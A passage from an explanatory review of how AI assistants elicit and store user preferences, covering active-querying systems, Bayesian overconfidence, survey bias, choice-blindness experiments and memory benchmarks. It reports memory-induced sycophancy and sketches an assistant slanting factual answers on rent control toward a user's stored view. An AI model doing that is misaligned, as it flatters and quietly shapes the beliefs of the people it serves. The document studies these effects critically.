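CAPE's simulated users were instructed to say they had no strong preference, rather than invent one, when asked about something outside their fixed profile. Many real people do invent one, as Converse found when he asked the public about policy. The tests therefore measure how well CAPE finds existing preferences when users without a preference say so, but not how it would perform with users who agree to a thorough explanation because somebody offered one.

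The profiles came from the benchmark in *PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025). Language models generated the personas and their preferences, so the links CAPE learned between preferences may be tidier than those in real people. A language model also labeled which preferences were relevant to each task. Its labels matched the majority view of three human judges 61.5% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

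Li and colleagues used the benchmark to test 21 language models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, on ten kinds of task. Each model could ask a simulated user up to five questions before answering. In 61 of the 210 combinations of model and task, asking about preferences produced replies that fit users worse on average than the same model's generic replies. The 29% failure rate mentioned earlier is the share of these combinations, not of single conversations. The best combination closed only 40% of the gap between generic replies and replies based on the full profile.

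The models asked about one and a half questions on average, and those that asked more tended to fit users better (a correlation of 0.445). When Li and colleagues fixed the number of questions at two, four or eight, replies improved on social tasks but got worse on math and science. Personalization also made the models less accurate. They answered 65.2% of problems correctly with no information about the user, 61.8% when they had the user's full profile, and 60.1% when they had to ask. Newer models may well do better.

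### Letting a language model write the questions

CAPE chooses from a list of questions that someone prepared. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, let a language model write its own. They called the approach GATE, for generative active task elicitation, and compared it with other methods in a study of 388 people. Some of them talked with GPT-4 for up to five minutes, and it used one of three kinds of question with each person:

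- It invented a specific case and asked for a judgment, such as whether the person would read a particular article about yoga and mental health.
- It asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether they enjoyed reading about health and wellness.
- It asked open-ended questions, such as what they did in their free time and why they liked it.

The conversations covered online articles, the rules for a valid email address, and when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread. Afterward, people judged a set of new cases and GPT-4 predicted their judgments. The researchers scored GPT-4 by the probability it gave to each person's actual answer, with higher scores for learning quickly.

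GPT-4's predictions improved after all three kinds of conversation, though for email addresses the gain was statistically significant only with the invented cases. Other participants wrote a paragraph describing what they wanted, much like an assistant's custom instructions. GPT-4 predicted preferences better from answers to yes-or-no questions than from these paragraphs in all three subjects, although the study was too small to confirm the difference for the moral questions. People generally found the conversations no more mentally demanding than writing, and often less.

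The written paragraphs also had problems. One person wrote that an email address should end in .com or co.uk, but later accepted one ending in .edu, an exception that came to mind only when they saw an example. This is a good reason to ask people about specific cases, including when asking about their values.

The GATE study is stronger evidence than the CAPE tests because its participants were real people, some of whom answered questions about ethics. But participants judged the new cases minutes after talking with GPT-4, so if the conversation influenced their views, it could have made their later judgments easier to predict. Li and colleagues looked for a shift in views and didn't find one.

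The wording of some questions may influence the answers. GPT-4 asked one participant how personal circumstances, "such as extreme hunger or poverty", affected the ethics of stealing bread. The question is open-ended, but it offers a sympathetic reason for stealing before the participant has thought of one. Query theory would predict a more lenient answer than if the question had mentioned a struggling shopkeeper. The participant answered that stealing bread to survive wasn't immoral. They may have believed this before they were asked, but we can't tell from the transcript.

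Li and colleagues also tried replacing the participants with simulated ones. GPT-4 imitated people well on articles and email addresses but not on the moral questions. Since tests of active querying rely heavily on simulated users, they are probably least trustworthy on the subjects that most involve a person's values.

### Later systems

GATE let GPT-4 choose the questions. Later systems returned to calculating which question to ask, and use the language model to word the questions and interpret the answers. OPEN (2024) calculated the information gain of possible comparisons between options and had a language model put the most informative one into words. *GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) extended this to several kinds of question for choosing investments. If a user types that they love volatility, a language model turns the remark into evidence that they tolerate risk. The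 system combines this evidence with the user's choices between portfolios in a single estimate.

Tiwari and colleagues found two problems with always picking the question with the highest calculated gain. Some kinds of question have a large calculated gain but rarely deliver it. A very informative answer can also make the system commit to a narrow set of possibilities, which makes it harder to learn from later answers. GUIDE therefore adjusts its calculations according to how much recent questions actually reduced its uncertainty. In tests with simulated investors, it gave better recommendations than earlier systems after the first few questions, but mixing different kinds of question made its later estimates less steady.

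Of these systems, *VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant to values. The researchers tested it on the answers of 5,652 people in the United States and Britain to the World Values Survey, which covers religion, politics, immigration, ethics and other subjects. VISTA picks the question that should give the most information about how the person would answer the others. It stops when the best remaining question is expected to give less than a set fraction of the information expected from the first. On average, it stopped after 6% of the questionnaire and achieved 94% of the improvement in predictions that all of a person's answers would have given. A standard method of adaptive testing achieved at most 42%.

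This is good evidence that a handful of answers about values can predict many others. But Xu and colleagues replayed answers that people had already given in an ordinary survey. Nobody answered the questions in the order VISTA chose, so the test can't show whether that order would have changed the answers. The test also measures VISTA's success by how well it predicts other answers from the same survey. If someone tends to agree with survey statements regardless of their content, a system that learns this tendency will predict their remaining answers well and appear to have learned their values.

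### How three yeses become near-certainty

When a system relies on Bayes' rule, a small mistaken assumption about how people answer can quickly make it overconfident. Suppose an assistant believes that every user wants either thorough or brief explanations, and starts at 50-50 between the two. It assumes that each answer is right 80% of the time. It then asks three questions, all framed toward thoroughness:

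- Would you like a thorough explanation?
- Should I cover the causes as well as the treatment?
- Would it help to go through each option in detail?

The user says yes to all three. Under the assistant's assumptions, someone who wants thoroughness says yes 80% of the time and someone who wants brevity 20% of the time, so each yes multiplies the odds that the user wants thoroughness by four. Three of them make the odds 64 to 1, a probability of 98.5%.

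| Answers so far | Chance that the user wants thoroughness | Expected gain from another such question |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0.28 bits |
| One yes | 80% | 0.18 bits |
| Two yeses | 94.1% | 0.07 bits |
| Three yeses | 98.5% | 0.02 bits |

The arithmetic is correct, but a user with no view might have said yes each time. The assistant can't infer this because it considered only two kinds of user. CAPE allows for indifference, but it relies on indifferent users to say that they are.

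The assistant could also be wrong about a user who does have a view. The user described earlier, who slightly prefers short explanations, says yes to a leading question about thoroughness 69% of the time. If the three answers were independent, about a third of such users would say yes to all of them, and the assistant would be 98.5% sure of the wrong preference.

In practice, the answers probably wouldn't be independent. If the user says yes to the causes and the details only to be consistent with the first yes, the assistant should have stayed at 80%.

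The last column of the table shows a further problem. The expected gain from a fourth question is less than a tenth of that from the first, so a system with a stopping rule like VISTA's might well stop here, and active querying without such a rule would move on to another subject. Offering a *short* explanation could reveal a user who agrees to everything, but the assistant's calculations assume that wording makes no difference, so they give this question the same expected gain as any other on the subject, 0.02 bits.

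The error can also spread to other preferences. If other users who wanted thoroughness usually wanted worked examples and technical terms too, the assistant will now predict that this user wants them. It learned those links from people who did want thoroughness, and the links may not hold for someone who merely agreed to it. In CAPE, the answer also affects which question comes next. If the second user had turned down a conversational tone only because the phrase sounded unserious, CAPE would still have asked about formal definitions next, and it might never have asked about humor.

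One remedy, discussed later, is for the system to include the possibility that the user has no view.

### When preferences change during the questions

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, tested what happens to active querying when its assumptions fail. They simulated people who judged pairs of cases, like the pairs of patients in the kidney studies, by weighting each feature and adding up the results. One system showed them random pairs. A second, the Bayesian system, chose pairs by information gain. A third chose the pair whose answer was most uncertain under its current estimate. After up to 50 comparisons, the researchers checked how well each system predicted 1,000 new choices.

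In some simulations, people changed their weights once, after 10, 20 or 30 comparisons. Some began to judge by a single feature, as real people do to save effort. Some went from one feature to many, and the rest switched to an entirely new set of weights. In other simulations, the weights changed slightly with every comparison, or the person reasoned in a way the system couldn't represent. The table compares the Bayesian system's questions with random ones.

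| What the simulated person did | How the Bayesian system compared with random questions |
|---|---|
| Changed weights once, with 5 features | Usually better, often within 10 to 20 comparisons of the change |
| Changed weights late or completely, with 10 features | About the same or worse |
| Kept the same weights but sometimes slipped when answering | Better, even with a lot of slips |
| Had slightly different weights each time | About the same at almost every level of variation |
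| Used rules, combinations of features or facts that the system lacked | Less of an advantage, or none, as the mismatch grew |

A late change in the user's preferences hurts active querying because the system chose its earlier questions to refine an estimate that is now out of date, and it uses the same estimate to choose the next question. Random questions don't depend on the estimate, so an error in it doesn't affect them. With ten features, the system also has much more to relearn. It would recover eventually, but only by asking many more questions, which active querying is meant to avoid.

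The third and fourth rows matter most for constructed preferences. Active querying worked well with a person who slips, who fits the standard model of choice, with fixed tastes and random errors. It gave no benefit with a person whose weights vary from one comparison to the next, who is more like someone putting together each judgment from whatever comes to mind. The two are hard to distinguish by their answers, as they were in the kidney studies.

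Keswani and colleagues suggest that a system could ignore early answers, or give more weight to recent ones, if it knew that people's preferences were still settling. This is reasonable for a long survey, but an assistant with only five questions would lose most of its answers by discarding the first three, and the fourth and fifth may depend on them anyway.

The simulations probably understate the problem for constructed preferences. The simulated people changed their weights on a schedule, regardless of what the system asked. A real person might start to care more about time on the waiting list because several questions in a row focused on it. Active querying is especially likely to produce such a run because it often returns to a feature whose weight is still uncertain. Random questions would also influence people, but they would be less likely to push each person further in the direction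 of their first answers.

These results concern people's judgments of particular cases. Keswani and colleagues say that the moral values behind such judgments are usually stable.

### Bias from choosing questions by earlier answers

Market researchers have used active querying for decades, and they found a bias that can occur even when people's tastes are stable. Hauser and Toubia (2005), in *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis*, studied a popular survey method that estimates how much a customer values each feature of a product. The method showed people two products and asked how strongly they preferred one to the other. After each answer, it picked a new pair with nearly equal estimated value, on the theory that close comparisons are more informative.

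Their simplest example has two features. To illustrate it with invented numbers, suppose a handle on a laptop bag is worth 20 points to a customer and a pocket is worth 10. The customer first says how much more they like the handle than the pocket. The true difference is 10, but suppose their answer is equally likely to be 15 points too high or 15 too low. The next question is about one feature by itself, and the customer answers it accurately. The survey chooses the feature that seems to be worth less, because a bag with that feature is closer in value to a bag without it, and then calculates the other feature's value using the first answer.

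| First answer (handle minus pocket) | Feature it asks about next | Estimate for the handle | Estimate for the pocket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 (15 too high) | Pocket | 10 + 25 = 35 | 10 |
| −5 (15 too low) | Handle | 20 | 20 + 5 = 25 |
| Average | | 27.5 | 17.5 |

The errors in the customer's answers average zero, but both estimates are too high by an average of 7.5 points, which is 75% for the pocket and 37.5% for the handle. If the survey had always asked about the pocket second, the estimates for the handle would have been 35 and 5, which average to the correct value of 20. The bias arises because the survey lets an error in the first answer decide the second question.

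Hauser and Toubia compare this to the winner's curse at auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's worth. Similarly, errors often make the pair that looks most evenly matched seem closer than it is. In their simulations, the bias was about 12 to 18%. It vanished when they kept the same questions but gave the simulated customers fresh errors, which confirms that the link between the errors and the questions caused it.

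They also looked at real answers about laptop bags, with 88 people answering fixed questions and 80 others answering adaptive ones. The adaptive estimates were 42% higher on average. The estimated value of a handle was about $28 with the adaptive questions and about $16 with the fixed ones, so a company thinking of charging $20 for a handle would have reached opposite decisions. Much of this gap must have other causes, since it is far larger than in the simulations and the groups contained different people. The estimated error in people's answers was also 16% higher with the adaptive questions, so close comparisons didn't make them answer more carefully.

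Combining answers from many people caused another error. The survey tended to ask people directly about the features they valued less, so the pooled answers about each feature overrepresented people who cared little about it. In one simulation, this made the pooled estimates 41% too low. A company that used its assistant's past conversations to learn what people typically want could run into the same problem. CAPE avoids it by learning from complete profiles, which include every user's preferences on every relevant question.

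The bias isn't a feature of all active querying. Hauser and Toubia found no sign of it in an adaptive method that asked people to choose between products without saying how strongly they preferred one. Other researchers argue that even the original bias need not be a concern. *Investigating Endogeneity Bias in Marketing* shows that, once the answers are in, an analysis can ignore how the survey chose its questions if it follows the likelihood principle, as Bayesian methods do. This principle holds that everything the data reveal about a person's tastes is in the likelihood, meaning the probability of the data given those tastes. For a whole conversation, the likelihood is the product, over all the questions, of

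P(answer | question, tastes) × P(question | earlier questions and answers)

The second factor, the probability of the system's next question, is the same whatever the user really wants, because the system picks that question based only on what it has already seen. The factor therefore cancels out when the system compares two theories about the user.

The two results are compatible because they answer different questions. Hauser and Toubia asked whether the estimates would average out to the truth if the same person took the survey many times. The likelihood argument is about what to believe after a single survey. Danaf, Guevara and colleagues (2020) explain in *Endogeneity in adaptive choice contexts* that adaptive questions are safe when the likelihood correctly describes how the answers came about. A system can achieve this by using all of a person's answers and choosing the starting questions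 without reference to that person's tastes.

Constructed preferences violate the first of those conditions. The formula assumes that an answer depends only on the current question and on fixed tastes. But in Shen and Liu's experiment, a decoy in the first session changed what students chose in the second. For people like these, an answer also depends on earlier questions. A system could add those questions to the first factor, but it would then need to know how strongly each one affects later answers. If it leaves them out, its Bayesian method will count the effects of its own questions as evidence about the user. Two people who started with the same tastes may then end up with different profiles because an early error led them to different questions.

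### Near-ties and unsettled preferences

Answers in the kidney studies were least stable on close cases, so a system that selects near-ties tends to ask the questions on which the user is most likely to change their mind. A slip is most likely to change the answer when the options are close. This may explain why the third system in the simulations by Keswani and colleagues, which always picked the pair that was hardest to call, lost its advantage over random questions when people made many slips.

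In principle, choosing questions by information gain is better than choosing the ones whose answers are hardest to predict. Suppose a system's model gives yes and no equal probability on each of two questions. In the model, the user has a firm view on the first question, equally likely to be yes or no, and will report it correctly 90% of the time. On the second, the user has no preference and will answer at random. The two answers are equally hard to predict, but the first question has an information gain of 0.53 bits and the second has zero, because a random answer provides no information about the user.

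This protection works only if the system already knows that the user doesn't care. With a new user it usually doesn't know, so it has to rely on how other people answered. For some questions, people's answers vary a lot and nothing else about a person predicts their answer. The question may concern a strong personal conviction that cuts across the usual types. For example, some people care intensely about whether an assistant should contradict them in front of a colleague. Or few people may have ever thought about the question, so they made up an answer on the spot. The question is well worth asking in the first case, but in the second it may create the preference it was supposed to find. The system can't distinguish the two cases using a dataset with only one answer from each person.

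## How the effects of early questions persist in the user and in the profile

Suppose a new user says yes to thorough explanations only because the assistant offered them. That answer is an artifact of the offer, and if it lasts, the result is lock-in. It can last in the profile, where the assistant keeps acting on it regardless of what the user now wants. It can also last in the user, who may come to like long explanations after asking for them or reading many of them. Deleting the entry would fix the profile but wouldn't undo a change in the user.

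### How questions affect what people look for

Some online stores offer a shopping agent that asks people which features matter to them and ranks the products to match. No agent asks about every feature, so one that helps people buy tents might ask about weight but not the warranty. In a shopping experiment, consumer researchers found that a feature influenced people's purchases more when the agent included it, with everything else kept equal. This is called the inclusion effect, and it may persist when people later make choices without an agent.

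The effect has several plausible causes, and how long it should last depends on the cause. If people rely on weight because the agent's list makes weight easy to compare, the effect should fade once the list is gone. If they take the question as a hint that experienced campers care about weight, they may still believe that the next time they buy a tent.

An assistant whose setup questions cover length and tone, but not whether it should challenge the user's reasoning, might teach people to judge its replies by length and tone. The same could happen with more serious matters that people haven't thought much about. Someone planning care for a dying parent might focus on cost and pain relief because the assistant asked about those, and give less thought to whether their parent wants to be at home. The shopping experiment is only indirect evidence for this, since people facing such a decision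 usually also hear from relatives and doctors, who raise other considerations.

### Choosing, and believing you have chosen

Answering a question might also change a preference because people come to like what they have chosen. Since the 1950s, psychologists have tested this by having people rate a set of items, choose between two they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The rating of the chosen item usually goes up and that of the rejected one goes down.

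Chen and Risen showed in 2010 that this design would produce the same result even if nobody's preferences changed. Suppose a woman's true liking is 7 for one poster and 5 for another, but her ratings vary a little and both happen to come out at 6. If she then has to choose, she will probably take the poster she likes more. When she rates them again, her ratings will average 7 and 5. The gap grows from zero to two points on average, but only because her first ratings were inaccurate and her choice revealed which poster she liked more.

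Researchers can correct for this by having a second group rate everything twice before choosing, so that the choice can't have caused any widening of the gap in that group. Experiments with this control have still tended to find that choosing changes preferences, but the effect is smaller than it appeared to be in the original design.

Swapped choices provide a cleaner test, because the experimenter decides which option people think they picked. In 2014, Petter Johansson and colleagues repeated their experiment with photographs of faces and then showed people the same pairs again. People had noticed no more than a third of the swaps. After a swap, they were more likely to choose the face they had originally rejected, and they rated it as more attractive when they saw it by itself. Their original tastes can't explain this, because they had favored the other face.

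Thomas Strandberg and colleagues found a similar effect with political attitudes in 2018. They asked people for their opinions on several issues, then secretly changed some of the answers to the opposite side. People corrected only about half of the changes, and a week later their attitudes were still closer to the false answers than before. The shift was considerably larger among people the experimenters had asked to argue for the position they supposedly held.

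This experiment is the most relevant of these to people's values, and it suggests a risk for assistants that show users a summary of their views. If the summary is wrong and the user doesn't notice, a follow-up such as "Why is this important to you?" could do more harm than the summary itself, because the user would start giving reasons for a view they never held.

Accepting a default may affect people's preferences less than making an active choice. In experiments on customizing products, people's earlier choices influenced their later ones, but less when the seller had set an expensive default. A user who never opens the settings menu has done little that could change their tastes.

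It is hard to predict how long such effects last. Shen and Liu cite one report of constructed preferences that persisted for years and another of preferences that faded within minutes. In their own experiment, students made the second set of choices about five minutes after the first, so the carry-over may not last a day. A second experiment makes it less likely that the students just remembered which product they had chosen. In it, people made six choices among personal computers, so each choice was harder to recall, and the decoys still affected their later choices. If people remember a lesson such as "memory matters more than speed", they could apply it to computers they have never seen.

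### What GATE's null result rules out

The best direct test of whether a language model's questions change people's views found no effect. In the GATE study, Li and colleagues compared people who had answered GPT-4's questions with people who had written a paragraph about their preferences. Both groups then judged the same new cases. If the questions had made people more lenient about stealing bread, for example, more of the first group should have called the thefts acceptable. The shares of people who said yes to each case were generally close in the two groups.

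This is good evidence against a large shift in the same direction for everyone, which would have pushed most of the points to one side of the line where the two groups agree. But the comparison could have missed several other kinds of change.

On the moral questions, 91 people had talked with GPT-4 and 30 had written a paragraph. If about half of each group says yes to a case, the difference between the groups has a 95% margin of error of about 21 percentage points. For email addresses, where the groups had 58 and 26 people, the margin is about 23 points. So the plot would look much the same whether the questions moved opinion by 10 points on a few cases or didn't move it at all.

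It would also miss changes that cancel out. GPT-4 bases each question on the earlier answers, so it could push people in different directions depending on how they started. Suppose 50 people in 100 would initially accept stealing from a large company. If ten people then went from yes to no and ten from no to yes, a fifth of the group would have changed their minds, but the share saying yes would still be 50%. The researchers couldn't check for this because they had no answers from before the conversations. Lock-in would often produce changes that cancel out, because it makes each person's later views depend on their own first answers.

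The conversations might also have made people's judgments easier to predict without changing the average opinion. For example, someone who told GPT-4 that need justifies theft might then have applied that rule strictly to every new case to stay consistent.

The comparison group also spent up to five minutes describing their preferences in writing. If stating a preference is enough to change it, both groups would have changed, and the difference between them would show only what GPT-4 added. Everyone judged the new cases right after the conversation or the writing, so the test also provides no evidence about later effects.

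The null result also may not generalize, because the researchers instructed GPT-4 to ask about something different each time. An assistant that asked five questions about the same uncertain preference would push people more in one direction.

### How one answer becomes a profile

An artifact can also persist without any change in the user. It happens in four steps:

1. The user's answer enters the profile.
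2. The assistant uses it to predict related preferences that it hasn't asked about.
3. The profile affects which replies the user gets.
4. The assistant treats the user's reactions to those replies as new evidence and updates the profile.

The fourth step can correct the original error or make it worse. To see when each happens, let the odds be the chance that the user wants thorough explanations divided by the chance that they want brief ones. After each reply, the assistant updates them:

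new odds = old odds × P(reaction | wants thorough) / P(reaction | wants brief)

Suppose a user who prefers brief explanations said yes to a thorough one, and the assistant is now 80% sure that they want thoroughness, which is odds of 4 to 1. It sends thorough replies and watches for requests for shorter ones. It assumes that people who want thoroughness make such a request after 10% of thorough replies, and people who want brevity after 60%. Each request therefore divides the odds by 6, and each reply without one multiplies them by 0.9 / 0.4 = 2.25.

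The table shows what happens after five thorough replies, depending on how often this user actually objects. The numbers are invented.

| How often the user objects | Objections in five replies | Assistant's confidence that the user wants thoroughness |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 3 | 9% |
| 40% of the time | 2 | 56% |
| 20% of the time | 1 | 94% |
| Never | 0 | 99.6% |

If the assistant is right about how often people object, the loop corrects itself. There is a 60% chance that the user objects to the first reply, which would cut the odds from 4 to 1 to about 0.67 to 1 and lead the assistant to send shorter replies. But if the user objects less than about 31% of the time, the assistant tends to become surer of the wrong preference. The user might be polite or in a hurry, or might not know that asking for a shorter reply would have any lasting effect. The user's taste is the same in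 every row, so the assistant's mistake is about how readily people complain.

The user's adjustment can make this worse. Someone who objects to 60% of long replies in the first week may object to 20% by the second month, perhaps because they have learned to skim. The assistant would then become more confident that the user prefers long replies, while receiving fewer of the objections that could correct it. It also doesn't learn how the user would react to short replies, because it has stopped sending them.

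The second step lets the assistant count the same answer twice. Suppose that among other users, 70% of those who want thoroughness also want worked examples, compared with 30% of those who want brevity. The assistant puts the odds that this user wants thoroughness at 4 to 1, so it calculates a 62% chance that the user wants examples and starts including them. The user scrolls past without comment, and the assistant records a liking for worked examples. Since that liking is more common among people who want thoroughness, the assistant raises the odds to about 9 to 1, or 90%, although the user has said nothing about thoroughness since the first yes.

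How an assistant stores preferences matters too. *Recalling Too Well* describes three popular memory systems. Mem0 extracts short pieces of text from long conversations, combines them and retrieves them in new conversations. Zep does something similar but stores the memories as a graph, and MemOS also extracts details such as the period a memory applies to. An entry like "prefers thorough explanations" is easy to store and retrieve, but it doesn't record that the user was only agreeing to an offer. An assistant that reads the entry six months later can't tell it from a preference the user volunteered.

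### Applying a preference where it doesn't belong

A stored preference also affects how an assistant interprets new requests. Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, express this with Bayes' rule:

P(intent | request, memory) ∝ P(request | intent, memory) × P(intent | memory)

The last term is what the assistant expects the user to want before reading the request. Suppose a user writes, "Quick question about my scan results", and people who want a short answer are three times as likely to phrase it that way as people who want a long one. Without any memory, an assistant that started at 50-50 would become 75% sure that the user wants a short answer. If the profile had already made it 90% sure that the user wants a long answer, the profile would outweigh the phrasing, and the assistant would still be 75% sure of that after reading the request.

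This is reasonable if the profile is right and applies to the request. Feng and colleagues tested whether language models can tell when a preference doesn't apply. In one of their examples, a user who likes music with a strong rhythm asks for audio to help them sleep, and the assistant recommends fast tracks. The models had to decide whether to ignore each stored preference, use it alongside general suggestions, or let it determine the reply. When the right decision was to ignore it, people were correct 86% of the time. The models were correct between 6% and 38% of the time, even though they were instructed to consider whether the preference applied.

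When memory held several preferences, people judged every one correctly in 73% of cases, and no model did so in more than 6%. The results only partly support Feng and colleagues' conclusion that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences. GPT-5 correctly ignored a single irrelevant preference less often than GPT-4.1 (12% against 28%), but Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, did worst at 6%. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, and GPT-4.1 generated the test cases, so newer assistants may behave differently with real users.

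A common error in the tests was the filter bubble, where the assistant offers only things that match a stored preference when general suggestions would also be appropriate. A user who once said they liked Thai food and now sees only Thai restaurants will choose a Thai restaurant, and that choice reinforces the stored preference because it looks like confirmation.

Telling a model to be careful may not be enough. On failures collected from a commercial assistant, reminding the model to judge whether each memory applied raised the average severity of errors from 1.9 to 3.3 on a five-point scale. Feng and colleagues lowered it to 1.1 with a method that asks how the user would have worded the request if they had wanted a remembered preference used, then compares that wording with the actual request.

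Stored beliefs raise a more serious problem than stored tastes. *PersistBench* (2026) uses the term memory-induced sycophancy for cases where a user's recorded opinions or identity influence an answer that should be neutral and factual. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) reports that memory systems may increase sycophancy across sessions. Suppose an assistant asks a new user about rent control during setup, and the user, who has no settled view, tentatively says they are in favor. Months later, the user asks how rent control affects housing supply. If the stored answer leads the assistant to stress the favorable studies, the user may become a real supporter, which would make the profile accurate. The later profile alone would not show that this support began with a casual answer.

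That chain of events is hypothetical. The tests cover one step in it, how memory changes a model's answers, but they don't measure how those answers change a person's politics. The possibility also shows why an assistant shouldn't always apply a memory, even a true one. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents ignore a memory, limit its influence, update it or use it when they should. When a question is factual, an agent should often ignore a user's political views, even if it has recorded them correctly.

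### When the user changes and the profile doesn't

Even a preference that was accurate when the assistant recorded it can go out of date. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape et al., 2026) tested whether models notice such changes, using six months of generated conversations for each of 360 simulated users, with an average of about 4,300 turns per user. Some life events changed a group of related preferences. The user mentioned the event in a short conversation without stating the new preferences, but sometimes expressed them later.

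One simulated user, who runs a restaurant, wants stories and calming images after a breakup. Her preferences change after a fire at the restaurant and a heritage award. The night before a radio debate, she asks for "a confidence jolt", and the model has to pick the best of five replies. The correct reply gives her three steps for the debate, while another tells a story, which suits her old preference.

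The best of the 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of the 4,245 questions correctly. When a preference had changed and a model got the question wrong, it picked the outdated preference 29.2% of the time on average, compared with the 25% expected from picking evenly among the four wrong replies. All 25 models were above 25%, so the tendency to pick outdated preferences is real but small. Models were only 2.7 percentage points less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, and they had trouble identifying what these users wanted in both cases.

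The researchers made the test hard by keeping only the questions that five models had all answered incorrectly without seeing the user's history, which were 9.4% of the candidates. When they instead kept every question that at least three of the models got wrong, accuracy rose by about 12 points and the outdated preference made up 54% of the wrong answers. The small figure on the main test may therefore understate models' tendency to choose outdated preferences.

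Better memory didn't solve the problem. Li, Paranjape and colleagues tested two newer models on 200 questions, giving them only the relevant conversations. GPT-6 Astra was right 27% of the time and Gemini 4 Argon 58%, no better than with the full history. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised their scores by 22 and 11 points. Search tools did worse than the full history, because a message about a new job or a fire rarely mentions how the person likes their replies. Searching for the relevant preference found the conversation about the life event less often than picking messages at random.

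When three annotators tried to infer a user's new preference from the old one and what the user had said about an event, at least two of them chose the intended preference for 87% of 60 questions. But a language model had written the changes to follow from the events, and real people's changes may be less predictable.

The old preferences in HorizonBench were real, so it doesn't directly test lock-in of preferences that are artifacts of elicitation. An artifact could be harder to remove from a profile. No life event, such as a fire or a new job, suggests that the entry is out of date, and a user who never held the preference can't announce that it has changed. They would have to notice the entry and object to it. The gain from a single added sentence suggests that such an objection would help, but the two models would still have been wrong about half and a third of the time.

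An assistant can also be too quick to update a profile. To make their simulations realistic, the researchers followed 160 people for 13 weeks. Each person described something new they planned to do and rated six preferences that it might affect, then rated them again about two weeks later. After 17.5% of 470 events, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Some of this movement was probably the ordinary inconsistency of people answering the same question twice. Even if all of it was real, most events did not produce a change that large, so an assistant that rewrote a profile after every new job would often replace a correct preference with a wrong one.

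The study included preferences about risk, planning and work style as well as food and activities, so it comes closer to studying values than most personalization research. But thirteen weeks is too short to show how a person's deeper commitments change.

### When persistence is useful

People often learn what they like by trying things, so what they learn shouldn't all be treated as an artifact. In *Constructing Stable Preferences*, Hoeffler and Ariely (1999) describe a middle position, held by most researchers, that people construct preferences when a subject is new to them and rely on more stable ones as they gain experience. On this view, a new user's first answers should affect later ones to some extent, because the user is learning.

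It is hard to know what users have learned. In *Do I Really Want to Buy This?*, Klein, Walsh and Zhang (2025) studied how far shoppers on a large Central Asian website discover their own preferences while searching for a smartphone. They had to account for what shoppers were also learning about the phones. An assistant faces a similar problem when a user stops objecting to long explanations. The user may have discovered that the detail helps, or may just have learned where the useful paragraph usually is.

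Preferences about AI replies seem to develop through use. In *Promptile*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 1,445 prompts from nine experienced ChatGPT users and interviewed the users. One first asked for a narrative presentation that people new to the topic could follow, then after several attempts settled on "storytelling expression for academic settings" and used it from then on. Participants kept instructions that worked and changed or dropped those that didn't. One participant said that a prompt that performed badly shouldn't be saved, even if it expressed what they wanted.

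That kind of persistence is healthy because the users had tried other wordings and could see what each one produced. The user who said yes to a thorough explanation and has never seen a short one hasn't been able to compare the two. Nine experienced users are a small sample, though, and most new users won't test their instructions as carefully.

A value can also persist because the user has committed to it, regardless of its results. Someone might decide to become vegetarian while answering an assistant's question about food, when a different question that day might not have prompted the decision. But if they endorse the decision after thinking about it, its origin is no reason to discard it. People make many of their commitments because somebody asked at the right moment. An assistant that reopened the matter before every meal would make the commitment harder to keep.

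So the order of the questions matters less than whether the user has since had a fair chance to reject the early answer. If the question was about how long explanations should be, a few short replies would give the user that chance, and a mistake wastes some reading time. If it was about end-of-life care, the user can't try the alternatives and compare them. An early answer could shape which options the assistant mentions, what the family discusses and what the user eventually signs. By then, everyone involved might sincerely believe that this was what the user had wanted all along.

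## Helping users form preferences they do not yet have

The user who said yes to a thorough explanation of back pain had no existing preference about length. A more neutral question would have influenced them less, but it couldn't have revealed a preference they didn't have.

According to *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026), AI agents usually treat people as experts who know what they want and have merely left something out, so they respond to a vague request with a clarifying question. Suppose an assistant asks whether its explanation of back pain should cover nerve root compression. A physical therapist can answer at once, but a patient may not know what the phrase means, so the assistant would first have to explain that a squeezed nerve can cause pain or numbness down the leg. Saracay and colleagues argue that agents should give this kind of help, through examples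 or explanations, when a user can't yet answer.

### Questions, examples and explanations

Saracay and colleagues' model of such a user is called CoPref. At each turn t of a conversation, the user has views about some set of features, S_t, and no views about the rest. The agent's next message can add to the set:

S_(t+1) = S_t ∪ {features the message unlocks}

The message a user needs depends on whether the feature is a search, experience, or credence feature. These terms come from economics. Buyers can judge a search good before buying it and an experience good only after using it, but they cannot reliably judge a credence good even after using it.

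| Kind of feature | What unlocks it | Example for someone buying a sweater |
|---|---|---|
| Search | A question | Color, for someone who always wears navy |
| Experience | An example | Neckline, for someone who needs to see a few |
| Credence | An explanation | A toxin-free certification, for someone who has never heard of it |

The same feature can be of different kinds for different people. A tailor could answer a question about seams that would baffle most shoppers.

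Saracay and colleagues tested this with 25 people, asking each about the features of a sweater. People could answer, say they didn't care, or say they weren't sure and ask for either examples or an explanation. Those who had been unsure stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% after reading an explanation.

The study supports the claim that a question is sometimes not enough, since people did ask for help, but it is weaker evidence that the help gave them preferences. The researchers counted any written answer as a preference, and someone who has just looked at several necklines may feel they ought to name one. The researchers didn't ask people again a week later or try a different set of examples. People also chose which kind of help they got, so the gap between 85% and 75% doesn't show that examples work better.

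### How well agents help simulated shoppers

Saracay and colleagues then built CoShop, a benchmark in which agents help CoPref users choose clothes, films or books. Each of the three catalogs has 100 simulated users, each representing a real customer. The user's target is the last item that customer bought or rated at least four stars out of five. A clothing shopper starts with views on about 4 of the roughly 37 features that describe the target.

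The agent talks with the user for up to five turns, searches the catalog and recommends five items. The user picks one, judging only by the features they now have views on. Team accuracy is the share of users who pick their target item, which requires the agent to find it and the user to recognize it.

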